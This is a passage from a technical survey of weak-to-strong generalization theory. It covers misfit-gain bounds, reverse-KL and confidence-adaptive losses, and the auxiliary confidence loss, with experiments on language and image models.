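Here *w̄* is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. If the student matches that average, the extra term is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit. On this account, a good student keeps what the possible supervisors have in common and leaves out what is peculiar to one supervisor's training.

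This average is usually impossible to compute, so Xu and colleagues worked out an example with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. As the student grows much larger than the supervisor, the extra term goes to zero while the misfit stays positive, which guarantees a gain. The example is extreme because almost all of each supervisor's prediction is noise from its own training, and the student gains by reproducing only part of that noise.

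### Experiments on gain and misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. A random five-layer network turned eight input numbers into 16 features, and each task was a linear function of those features. The supervisor used a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one, both pretrained on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. For each of 100 newly drawn tasks, the researchers then trained the supervisor's final layer on true values and the student's final layer on the supervisor's predictions.

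They plotted gain against misfit for every task, and the two were almost equal. The same was true when they gave the student the true features, and when they made both models' features by adding noise to the true network, with more noise for the supervisor. For a linear final layer on the true features, the two must be equal apart from sampling error, so that case mainly confirms the calculation, and the cases with imperfect features are more informative.

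The next tests used real data, again with fixed networks and a trainable linear layer:

| Task | Student | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Three molecular datasets: solubility (ESOL), hydration energy (FreeSolv) and lipophilicity (Lipop) | 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the data | 2-layer transformers of different widths, pretrained for 2 passes |
| Essays by English learners, with scores from 1 to 5 on six criteria | BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters | Miniature versions of BERT |
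| French reviews of public services, with scores from 0 to 4 | CamemBERT-large, a French model with 335 million parameters | Smaller French models |

Gain rose with misfit on the molecular data, and the two language tasks largely followed the same trend.

In the artificial tasks, the team also tried non-convex classes by passing the linear layer's output through a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid). Gain still tracked misfit closely, even though the theorem no longer applied. These are mild departures from convexity, because only one linear layer is trained. Finetuning a whole language model is a much larger departure.

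The result reversed when the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The student now did worse than its supervisor, by a margin that grew with the misfit, and the plot was a mirror image of the original. The supervisor's labels were nearly true, so the misfit was almost entirely the student's own error. The same amount of disagreement can therefore mean a gain or a loss, depending on which model has the better features.

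The larger model is not always the stronger one. The researchers cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each and made the eight-layer network the student again. With so little data, it learned worse features than the two-layer network, and misfit again corresponded to a loss. They concluded that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features.

### Choosing among supervisors

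The theorem also suggests a way to choose between several supervisors. A developer would train a separate student on each supervisor's labels, then deploy the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. Charikar and colleagues tried this with eight supervisors on each molecular dataset and averaged the results over three data splits.

| Dataset | Width of the chosen supervisor | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Its student's error | Lowest error of any student |
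|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on Lipop and ESOL but only the fourth best on FreeSolv. Lower values of the bound still tended to go with better students on all three datasets.

The bound itself was much less accurate than the ranking. An error can't be negative, yet the bound was negative for four of the eight supervisors on ESOL and one on FreeSolv. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was larger than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the misfit overstated the gain, by 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL and 0.1 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. Charikar and colleagues attribute the negative values to the extra terms in the second version of the theorem, which were evidently not small here. On data like this, the misfit is not a safe estimate of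 the gain, even though the two may rise together across supervisors.

Always choosing the widest supervisor (width 96) would have been simpler and worked at least as well. It would have given the same students on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. The proposed rule also requires knowing the supervisor's error on the true task, and anyone with enough true labels to measure that could use them to test the students directly.

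### Differences between the two models' features

The theorem links the gain to what the student can't fit, but it doesn't explain why a strong model couldn't fit a weak one's errors. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Discrepancies are Virtue* for cases where both models can do the task and the supervisor's errors come mostly from noise in its own training labels.

They give the example of recognising a car's brand from a photograph. One model might use the logo and another the overall design, and either could be enough. If the supervisor relies on the design and trains on noisy labels, its errors will depend on details of the design. These errors are unpredictable to a student that uses only the logo, so they behave like random noise and average out over many examples.

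In the mathematical version, each model has a limited set of useful features. Let *d*<sub>w</sub> be the number of independent directions covered by the supervisor's features, *d*<sub>s</sub> the number covered by the student's, and *k* the amount of overlap between them. The supervisor trains on *n* true labels with noise of variance *σ*², and the student trains on *N* weak labels. For normally distributed features, the errors due to noise are

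$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w \qquad\quad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(k+\frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-k)\right)$$

The student inherits all the noise in the overlapping directions, however many weak labels it has. In the remaining directions, the noise shrinks by a factor of *d*<sub>s</sub>/*N*.

For a supervisor with 200 directions, a student with 100, and 1,000 weak labels, the student's noise error is 14.5% of the supervisor's if the overlap is 10 and 50.5% if it is 90. With unlimited weak labels, these figures would fall to 5% and 45%. If both models can represent the task exactly, the supervisor's noise that the student does not inherit in that limit is the leftover misfit in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues.

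The student in this example has fewer useful directions than its supervisor. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that stronger pretrained models often need fewer directions for a given task, because they represent it more concisely. A strong student may therefore be unable to copy its supervisor's noise, even though the student is the larger network.

In their simulations, which used these numbers of directions, the student beat its supervisor when the overlap was 10. Given enough weak labels, it also beat a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's true labels, but this advantage disappeared once there were many true labels. When the overlap was 90, the student still beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. When the researchers reduced the label noise until it was no longer the main source of error, the student sometimes failed to beat even its supervisor.

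They also tested the idea on estimating people's ages from about 24,000 photographs of faces. The student was CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and the supervisors were five ResNet image classifiers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) tended to be higher for supervisors with less measured overlap with the student, and it rose when they added noise to the training labels.

The overlap result is weaker than it looks. The two models' feature spaces had different sizes, so the researchers lined them up with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. After a random rotation, the measured overlap is about the same whatever the models have learned, so it mostly reflects the sizes of the feature spaces. The simulations are better evidence because the researchers set the overlap directly.

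The explanation fits Goel and colleagues' finding that gains are larger when the two models make less similar errors. But it covers only errors that would change if the supervisor were trained on a different sample of noisy labels. A supervisor can also make systematic errors because its features can't represent the task. For these, the analysis guarantees only that the student's error won't exceed the supervisor's by more than a small amount. A human supervisor's errors could well be of this kind.

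### Gains without different features

A student can sometimes improve on a supervisor that has the same features, but given unlimited weak labels and enough training, it would end up copying the supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the same happens even to a student with far more features than its supervisor. Unless training stops early, the student's error converges to the supervisor's, and there is neither misfit nor gain.

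With a limited number of weak labels, the student doesn't have enough information to copy its supervisor completely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses linear regression in which both models use the same features and training rule, and the student fits every label exactly. The student does better than its supervisor only when the number of weak labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little of the task, and with too many it picks up the supervisor's noise. Depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary, the range can split into two intervals.

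In this case the misfit is zero on the training examples and appears only on new inputs. The projection theorem doesn't explain the gain, because the class contains the supervisor's function and the student isn't the point in the class closest to that function. The result suggests that adding weak labels can eventually be harmful. The paper cites a large study of distillation in language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that beyond some point, more labels from a weaker teacher reduced the student's advantage towards zero.

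### The conjecture about classification

Charikar and colleagues proved their theorem only for squared loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) later extended it to other losses. Charikar and colleagues expected less imitation to help in classification too, where they thought additional loss terms would probably be needed. They pointed to experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which such a term reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor and improved its accuracy.

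They also gave a reason why the kind of disagreement might matter more in classification. In regression, if the student's function class is convex and contains the true function, fitting the labels can only move the student from the supervisor's function towards the true one, so all the misfit is "in the correct direction". Burns and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on equally accurate labels could perform very differently depending on which examples were mislabelled. No projection argument guaranteed that a classifier would disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor was wrong.

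The conjecture also extends from leftover misfit to misfit that an added loss term induces. Such a term changes what the student fits, much like moving the constant away from 1.25 in the two-input example, where moving it towards 1.0 helps and moving it towards 1.5 does harm. The term can help only if the student's own predictions contain information about where the supervisor is wrong.

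## Classification: the same result with the KL divergence reversed

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit theorem to classification, where models predict probabilities and cross-entropy replaces squared error. The student's loss is again lower than the weak supervisor's by at least the misfit, but the student has to train on reverse KL, which takes the student's prediction as its first argument, where ordinary cross-entropy training has the weak label. The theorem also needs a convex class of students, which the output layer of a normal classifier doesn't provide.

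### Bregman divergences

The proof for squared loss treated the average squared difference as a squared distance, and the student as the nearest point to the supervisor. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it isn't a distance. But squared error and KL divergence are both *Bregman divergences*, and the geometric fact the proof relies on holds for all Bregman divergences.

To build a Bregman divergence, take a smooth function *ψ* whose graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. For two numbers *p* and *q*, the divergence is

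$$D_\psi(p,q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \psi'(q)\,(p-q)$$

The divergence is the height of the graph of *ψ* above its tangent at *q*, measured at *p*, so it is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. If *ψ*(*p*) = *p*², the divergence is (*p* − *q*)². If *ψ*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), it is KL(*p*‖*q*) for a yes-or-no question, where *p* and *q* are probabilities of "yes".

Let *f*, *w* and *s* now stand for the probability of "yes" according to the truth, the supervisor and the student. The conditions match those for regression. The student's class of probability functions is convex and contains *f*, and the student has the smallest average KL(*s*‖*w*) of any function in the class. Then

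$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(f,s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(f,w) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$$

The supervisor can again be any function. If the student only comes close to the smallest misfit, the inequality still holds up to a small error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also prove a version for more than two classes.

### Why the student's prediction comes first

Write *ℓ*(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the log-odds of a probability. The following identity holds on every input:

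$$\mathrm{KL}(f\|w) = \mathrm{KL}(f\|s) + \mathrm{KL}(s\|w) + (f-s)\big(\ell(s)-\ell(w)\big)$$

Averaged over the inputs, the last term is the rate at which the misfit KL(*s*‖*w*) changes when the student takes a small step from *s* towards *f*. As in the proof for squared loss, convexity keeps this step inside the class. No function in the class has a smaller misfit than the student, so the rate is zero or positive. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit. Adding the entropy of the truth to both sides gives the statement about cross-entropy.

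With forward KL, a small step changes the misfit at a different rate, the average of (*f* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)/(*s*(1 − *s*)). This rate is also zero or positive at the minimum, but it isn't the term in the identity. Yao and colleagues independently proved the theorem for reverse KL and found that their proof would need an extra assumption to cover forward KL.

Forward KL does keep a weaker guarantee under the same conditions. Rearranging its small-step condition gives

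$$\mathbb{E}\left[f\,\frac{w}{s} + (1-f)\,\frac{1-w}{1-s}\right] \le 1$$

An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f\log\frac{w}{s} + (1-f)\log\frac{1-w}{1-s}\right] \le 0$$

The left-hand side is the student's error, KL(*f*‖*s*), minus the supervisor's, KL(*f*‖*w*). A student trained with forward KL therefore can't have a higher loss than its supervisor. Reversing the KL divergence also guarantees the size of the improvement.

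Suppose two inputs have the same true probability, and the student has to give the same probability on both. The student's class is then convex and contains the truth. Reverse KL makes the student average the supervisor's log-odds over the two inputs, while forward KL makes it average the supervisor's probabilities.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weak labels | 0.5 and 0.99 | 0.55 and 0.1 |
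| Supervisor's error | 0.256 | 0.378 |
| Reverse-KL student's prediction | 0.909 | 0.269 |
| Reverse-KL student's error | 0.0004 | 0.240 |
| Reverse-KL student's misfit, KL(*s*‖*w*) | 0.256 | 0.138 |
| Forward-KL student's prediction | 0.745 | 0.325 |
| Forward-KL student's error | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| Forward-KL student's misfit, KL(*w*‖*s*) | 0.193 | 0.124 |

For the reverse-KL student, error and misfit add up to the supervisor's error in both cases, as the theorem requires. In case A, the forward-KL student has a misfit of 0.193, but its error is only 0.179 below the supervisor's, so the same inequality fails. In case B, however, the forward-KL student has a lower error than the reverse-KL student. So although the theorem lets us predict the gain from reverse KL, it doesn't imply that reverse KL is the better loss.

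Yao and colleagues also proved a version for students that can't represent the truth exactly and that train on only *n* weak labels. They state that the error from the limited sample shrinks as 1/√*n*, faster than the 1/∜*n* that Charikar and colleagues proved for regression. Their proof of this rate assumes that an average close to zero stays close to zero when its terms get different weights. This isn't generally true, because positive and negative terms may cancel under one set of weights but not another, so the slower rate is safer to rely on.

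### Lower loss without higher accuracy

The theorem bounds the loss but not the number of correct answers. In case B, "yes" is the more probable answer on both inputs. The supervisor chooses "yes" on only one of them, where it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55. The reverse-KL student's loss is lower by more than a third of the supervisor's error, as the theorem guarantees, but the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.269 on both inputs and so chooses "no" both times.

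This happened because the supervisor's second label, 0.1, was overconfident. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence in the wrong class heavily, so a milder prediction reduces the loss even when it falls on the wrong side of 0.5. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to rise with misfit in practice, since a reasonable loss correlates with accuracy, but they say they have no proof. Performance gap recovered (PGR) usually compares accuracies, so the theorem gives no lower bound on PGR.

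### Averaging many output layers

A classifier normally computes a score for each input, often as a weighted sum of the network's features, and applies the logistic function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) to the score to get a probability. The scores form a convex class, as in regression, but the probabilities don't.

For example, with a single feature *x*, the output layers *σ*(*x*) and *σ*(3*x*) have an average of 0.842 at *x* = 1, which a single layer could produce with a weight of 1.67. At *x* = 2 that layer would give 0.966, but the average of the two is 0.939. No single weight matches both values, so the average lies outside the class.

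Yao and colleagues' theorem requires the model's possible probability outputs to form a convex class. They present it as a guarantee for finetuning a model's last linear layer because linear functions form a convex class, but this establishes convexity only for the scores.

Training on the scores does lead to a different guarantee. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's general theorem covers any well-behaved Bregman divergence, and their list includes one, with *ψ*(*z*) = log(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>), that takes scores as its inputs and equals forward KL between the corresponding probabilities. Applied to an ordinary logistic layer that can represent the truth, the theorem gives

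$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,f) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$$

Here the student trains with standard cross-entropy, and the gain is again at least the misfit. But the error is now measured by the KL divergence with the truth as the second argument, which is infinite when the true answer is certain and the student isn't. The result is therefore of little use for questions with definite answers.

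To keep the usual measure of error, Mulgund and Pabbaraju enlarge the student's class. They put *k* logistic output layers, or *heads*, on the same fixed network and let the student predict a weighted average of their probabilities:

$$s(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{k} \lambda_a\,\sigma\big(z_a(x)\big), \qquad \lambda_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_{a=1}^{k}\lambda_a = 1$$

Here *z*<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*) is the score from head *a*, and training adjusts both the heads and the weights *λ*<sub>*a*</sub>. With enough heads, this covers every possible average and restores convexity. An exact match could require one more head than there are inputs, which is impractical, so they bound the error from using fewer. For *c* classes,

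$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(f,s) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(f,w) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\|w) + O\!\left(\sqrt{c/k}\right)$$

For two classes, the extra term is of order 1/√*k* regardless of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many heads. The proof draws *k* heads at random from the best possible mixture. The misfit of their average exceeds the mixture's by an amount of order 1/*k*, and converting this excess into a difference in error requires taking a square root.

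The constant in front of √(*c*/*k*) can be very large. Let *ρ* be the largest value of 1/*p*, averaged over the inputs, where *p* is a probability that some head in the class could give to an answer. The main part of the extra term is then ½*ρ*<sup>3/2</sup>√(*c*/*k*). If heads can give probabilities as low as 0.01 on every input, *ρ* is 100. With two classes and 100 heads, the term is then about 71, while a classifier that always gives each class 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's numerical checks suggest that *ρ* could replace *ρ*<sup>3/2</sup>, which would still leave a term of about 7.

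The theorem also requires *ρ* to be finite, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. A class that meets this requirement keeps its predictions away from 0 and 1. Realizability means the class contains the true probabilities, so they can't be 0 or 1 either. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a science question with one right answer, however good the student's features are.

### Tests on text and images

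Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated Charikar and colleagues' artificial regression experiment with classification tasks of 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. The students had 100 heads and trained on reverse KL. Gain and misfit were almost equal across the 100 tasks in each setting, although the points were more scattered with 100 classes.

For the language tests, the supervisor was the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the students were its three larger relatives. The four datasets were:

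- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about a passage
- SciQ
- CosmosQA, which tests reading and common sense
- Amazon Polarity, with positive and negative product reviews

The researchers kept all the networks fixed and trained only the heads, starting from ten random initialisations. Every student had a lower test loss than the supervisor. On all four datasets, larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. Accuracy never fell with student size except on BoolQ.

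These students were less accurate than those that Burns and colleagues trained on the same datasets. One reason is that Burns and colleagues finetuned the whole network. Another is that reverse KL on a mixture of heads can have many local minima, and training may settle in a poor one, whereas cross-entropy on a single logistic layer has only one. The theorem assumes that training finds a solution close to the best one.

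In the image tests, AlexNet supervised two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The stronger student, a vision transformer, had higher misfit and higher accuracy on both CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). On ImageNet, it beat the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same pair of models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju had changed both the loss and the number of heads, so it's unclear which change helped. They leave a proper benchmark to future work.

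They also tried 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as they added heads, then largely levelled off. They suspect that ImageNet has too many classes for the trend to appear. With 100 heads, √(*c*/*k*) is 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for 1,000.

On the real datasets, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, although the theorem says it should be at least as large, apart from an error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the shortfall to a failure of realizability, the assumption that the student's class contains the true answers. Strong models trained on the true labels still had a substantial test loss, so the student was failing to fit some of the truth as well as the supervisor's errors. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student's class does contain,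 the gain and the misfit were much closer. This supports their explanation, but a developer who used the misfit to estimate the gain on the true answers would still overestimate it.

### Bounds without a convex class

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, dropped the conditions on the student's class altogether. They assume only that no model ever gives a class a probability below some *γ* greater than zero. Then

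$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f\|s) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f\|w)\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2}{\gamma}\log\frac1\gamma\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(w\|s)}$$

The student's error can be higher or lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so the bound allows harm as well as gain. The limit on the gain matters because training minimises the disagreement. If training reduces it to zero, the student cannot improve on its supervisor.

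This is certainly right for a student that copies every prediction, but for a student that copies less, the bound is too loose to show where training should stop. The team's later paper on reverse KL reduces the constant on the gain side to √2/*γ*. Its experiments use a *γ* of 0.001, which makes the constant about 1,400. With that *γ*, no model's error can exceed about 6.9, so the bound limits the gain only when the average disagreement is below about 0.00002.

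The experiments are better evidence for the warning. Yao and colleagues used small models from GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models, to train larger ones to recognise the less harmful of two replies. The students' accuracy fell with more passes through the data. GPT-2-XL, the largest student, ended up below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%.

The same paper bounds the student's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For two classes, the usual measure of calibration error differs between student and supervisor by at most √(1 − e<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the average KL divergence between them. This bound is much tighter, since with a divergence of 0.01 the two errors can differ by at most 0.1. A student that copies closely will therefore inherit its supervisor's overconfidence or underconfidence. In the experiments, the small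 supervisors were better calibrated than the large students, so longer training improved the students' calibration but reduced their accuracy.

The inequality that Xu and colleagues proved for squared loss, which averages over training runs instead of assuming convexity or realizability, also has a version for classification. It does without a technical condition of the Bregman theorem as well, called sequential consistency, which requires predictions to converge when their divergence goes to zero. For two classes, the inequality is

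$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f\|s) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(f\|w) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\|w) + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f-s)^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(s)-\bar\ell_w\big)^2}$$

where *ℓ̄*<sub>w</sub> is the average log-odds of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. The proof splits the supervisor's error into a *bias*, which is the error of this average, and a *variance*, which is the scatter of individual supervisors around it. A student that matches the average removes the scatter. With this KL divergence, the right average is over log-odds, so supervisors that gave 0.5 and 0.99 would average to 0.909 and not to 0.745.

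The inequality holds for any pair of models and any training method, because assumptions are needed only to bound the last term. Even a student that has learned nothing satisfies it, with a large last term. Guaranteeing a gain requires showing that this term is smaller than the misfit. Xu and colleagues showed this for their ridge-regression example, but for cross-entropy they only conjecture that larger students will approach the average supervisor. The inequality also averages over training runs, so it guarantees nothing about any single student.

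They tested the idea by finetuning several copies of a weak model on separate parts of the data and averaging their log-odds. On Amazon Polarity, students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor, mainly because the variance fell. This agrees with the theory, but averaged labels are usually better, and that alone might explain the improvement.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that confident students should gain more. They rewrite the misfit as reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's prediction, so lower entropy appears to tighten the bound. But a student can't become more confident without changing its log-odds, and if these move away from the average supervisor's, the last term increases. The argument is a reason to try confident students, but it doesn't prove that they do better.

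### Reverse KL as a training loss

Yao and colleagues propose reverse KL as a practical replacement for cross-entropy, using a single output head and without trying to make the set of possible student models convex. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to any class to which the supervisor gives high probability, so the student has to spread its probability as the supervisor does. Reverse KL weights each class by the student's own probability, so the student can give very little probability to classes to which the supervisor gives only moderate probability.

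For a yes-or-no question, the two losses differ most when the label is doubtful. The "pull" in the table below is the rate at which the loss changes with the student's log-odds. It measures how strongly a training example moves the student towards its label.

| Student's prediction | Weak label | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Pull, forward KL | Pull, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
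| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

When a student confidently rejects a label of 0.6, its loss under reverse KL is less than half its loss under forward KL. When the label is 0.99, the two losses are equal. Reverse KL therefore gives a lower loss than forward KL for confident disagreement only when the label is uncertain.

Under reverse KL, the predictions of an already confident student hardly change, whatever the label. An undecided student's predictions move towards a confident label more than twice as fast as they would under forward KL. Reverse KL thus protects the confident predictions that a student brings from pretraining, but where the student is undecided, it speeds up the copying of confident labels, including wrong ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

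They also test reverse cross-entropy, −Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> log *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Unlike forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy, reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy aren't equivalent, because they differ by the entropy of the student's prediction, which training changes. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the student towards a confident prediction even when the label is uncertain. For a label of 0.6, it is lowest when the student predicts 1, whereas reverse KL is lowest when the student predicts 0.6.

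The theory for this loss is weak. Yao and colleagues derive a bound for *m* classes with an added term of log *m*, which they call negligible when there are two classes. But log 2 is 0.69, the loss of a classifier that always answers 50%, and a reasonably calibrated supervisor that does better than chance already has a lower loss.

### Results on preference data

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on two datasets of paired chatbot replies. The model has to pick the less harmful reply in CAI-Harmless and the more helpful one in the part of HH-RLHF that they used. They trained the supervisor on 4,000 pairs with true labels, had it label another 4,000, and used 4,000 for testing. Six pairings of GPT-2 models on the two datasets gave 12 comparisons.

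Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia models, the reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12. The researchers suggest that Pythia supervisors assign less noisy probabilities to the class they don't choose, leaving less noise for reverse KL to ignore. Their original argument assumed several competing classes. It can't account for these results because, with two classes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. The different treatment of doubtful and confident labels is a more likely cause.

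They also ran larger Qwen2.5 models on CAI-Harmless, with three runs for each entry. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Supervisor and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.28 | 95.36 |
| 3 and 14 | 95.90 | 95.70 | 95.80 | 96.10 |
| 7 and 14 | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.51 | 96.82 |

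Reverse cross-entropy improved on ordinary cross-entropy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Reverse KL gained 0.3 and 0.4 points in two pairings and lost 0.1 in the third. These differences may not mean much, because cross-entropy and forward KL (the first two columns) differ by up to 0.3 points even though they should train the same student. Most of the reversed losses' gains are no larger than that.

The differences were much bigger when the researchers damaged the labels by swapping the supervisor's probabilities for the two replies on part of the training data. With 30% of the labels swapped, a GPT-2-Medium student taught by GPT-2-Base scored 81.7% with forward KL and 90.0% with reverse KL. With 40% swapped and GPT-2-Large as the student, the scores were 84.8% and 91.4%. Each score came from a single run, and the labels were swapped at random, regardless of difficulty. Random errors are the easiest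 for a strong student to filter out, so the result may not carry over to a supervisor's own mistakes.

None of the theorems covers these experiments. The models turn a score into a probability with a logistic function, so their predictions don't form a convex class. The inequality of Xu and colleagues does apply, but its last term is unknown. For classification, the proofs show that loss falls by at least the reverse-KL misfit when the class is convex and contains the truth, and that this holds approximately for mixtures of many heads. The claim that reverse KL makes an ordinary finetuned language model more accurate rests on experiments, and their results are mixed.

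### Doubtful labels

Xu and colleagues tested reverse cross-entropy on labels they had made artificially uncertain. They moved every label towards 0.5 by the same factor, so that a label of 1 could become 0.5005, but the preferred answer stayed the same. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even at this extreme, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy got rapidly worse. The ideal prediction for such a label under ordinary cross-entropy is 0.5005, so a small training error is enough to put the student on the wrong side of 0.5. With reverse cross-entropy the ideal prediction is still 1, and Xu and colleagues prove that moving the labels this way doesn't change which student is best under reverse cross-entropy.

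Lowering a label's confidence this way does not change how likely the label is to be right. But when a well-calibrated supervisor is itself unsure, its answers are more likely to be wrong. It is wrong on 45% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.55, so a loss that treats those answers as certain could teach the student many errors.

Their comparison on natural weak labels, which finetuned the whole network, gave opposite results on the two preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six pairings, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On CAI-Harmless, it did worse in five of six, by up to 1.1 points. Three of those five pairings used Qwen models, whereas Yao and colleagues report three wins for reverse cross-entropy with the newer Qwen2.5 models on the same dataset. Accuracy was about 93% to 96% on CAI-Harmless and 66% to 69% on HH-RLHF,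 so the supervisors' labels were probably much less certain on HH-RLHF. The pattern fits the idea that reversing the loss helps when labels are doubtful and wastes information when they are reliable.

Xu and colleagues therefore combined the two losses. Their *confidence-adaptive cross-entropy* uses the reversed loss for a chosen share of the labels, those with the lowest confidence, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. They also tried a method that other researchers had developed for noisy labels, which uses a weighted sum of both losses on every example. One of these combinations had or tied for the best score in all 12 comparisons. On CAI-Harmless, the confidence-adaptive loss improved on ordinary cross-entropy by less than one point in every pairing.

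The largest improvement came on HH-RLHF, where a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised students with 7 and 14 billion. With ordinary cross-entropy, the larger student scored 66.0%, below the smaller student's 68.5%. With the confidence-adaptive loss, both reached 69.2%.

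## The auxiliary confidence loss

Reversing the KL divergence protects predictions the student is already confident about, but the weak label is still the only target. The auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the student's own current answer to the target. It produced the largest improvement in their study. Later researchers have often used it as a baseline, but their results with it have been much less consistent.

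### The formula

For a yes-or-no question, let *w* be the weak label's probability of "yes" and *s* the student's. The *hardened prediction* *ŝ* is 1 if *s* is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w,s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat s,s)$$

The first term is the naive finetuning loss. The second term falls as the student becomes more confident in its current answer, whichever answer that is. The weight *α* sets the balance between them.

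Cross-entropy multiplies each probability in the target by a number that depends only on the student's prediction. Mixing the two targets first therefore gives the same loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat s,\; s\big)$$

In this form, the method is ordinary cross-entropy training with a different label. The new label changes during training because *ŝ* switches between 0 and 1 whenever the student's prediction crosses the threshold.

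Burns and colleagues raised *α* steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to a final value of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. The method resembles older techniques from semi-supervised learning, in which a model has labels for only some of its examples and learns from its own confident answers on the rest.

### Two stable predictions

Suppose the weak label is 0.7, *α* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. If the student's current probability for "yes" is below the threshold, its prediction counts as 0 and the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. If the probability is above the threshold, the prediction counts as 1 and the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85.

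| Student's prediction | Hardened prediction | Target | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 | up |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 | down |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.85 | up |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | down |

Each target is on the same side of the threshold as the answer that produced it, so a student that reaches 0.35 or 0.85 stays there. Under naive finetuning, all four students would move towards 0.7.

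The loss is about 0.65 at the lower stable point (0.35) and 0.42 at the upper one (0.85). Training moves in small steps, so a student at 0.35 would have to pass through 0.5, where the loss is 0.69, to reach the lower loss at 0.85. Which stable point the student reaches therefore depends on which side of the threshold it is on when the confidence term begins to affect training.

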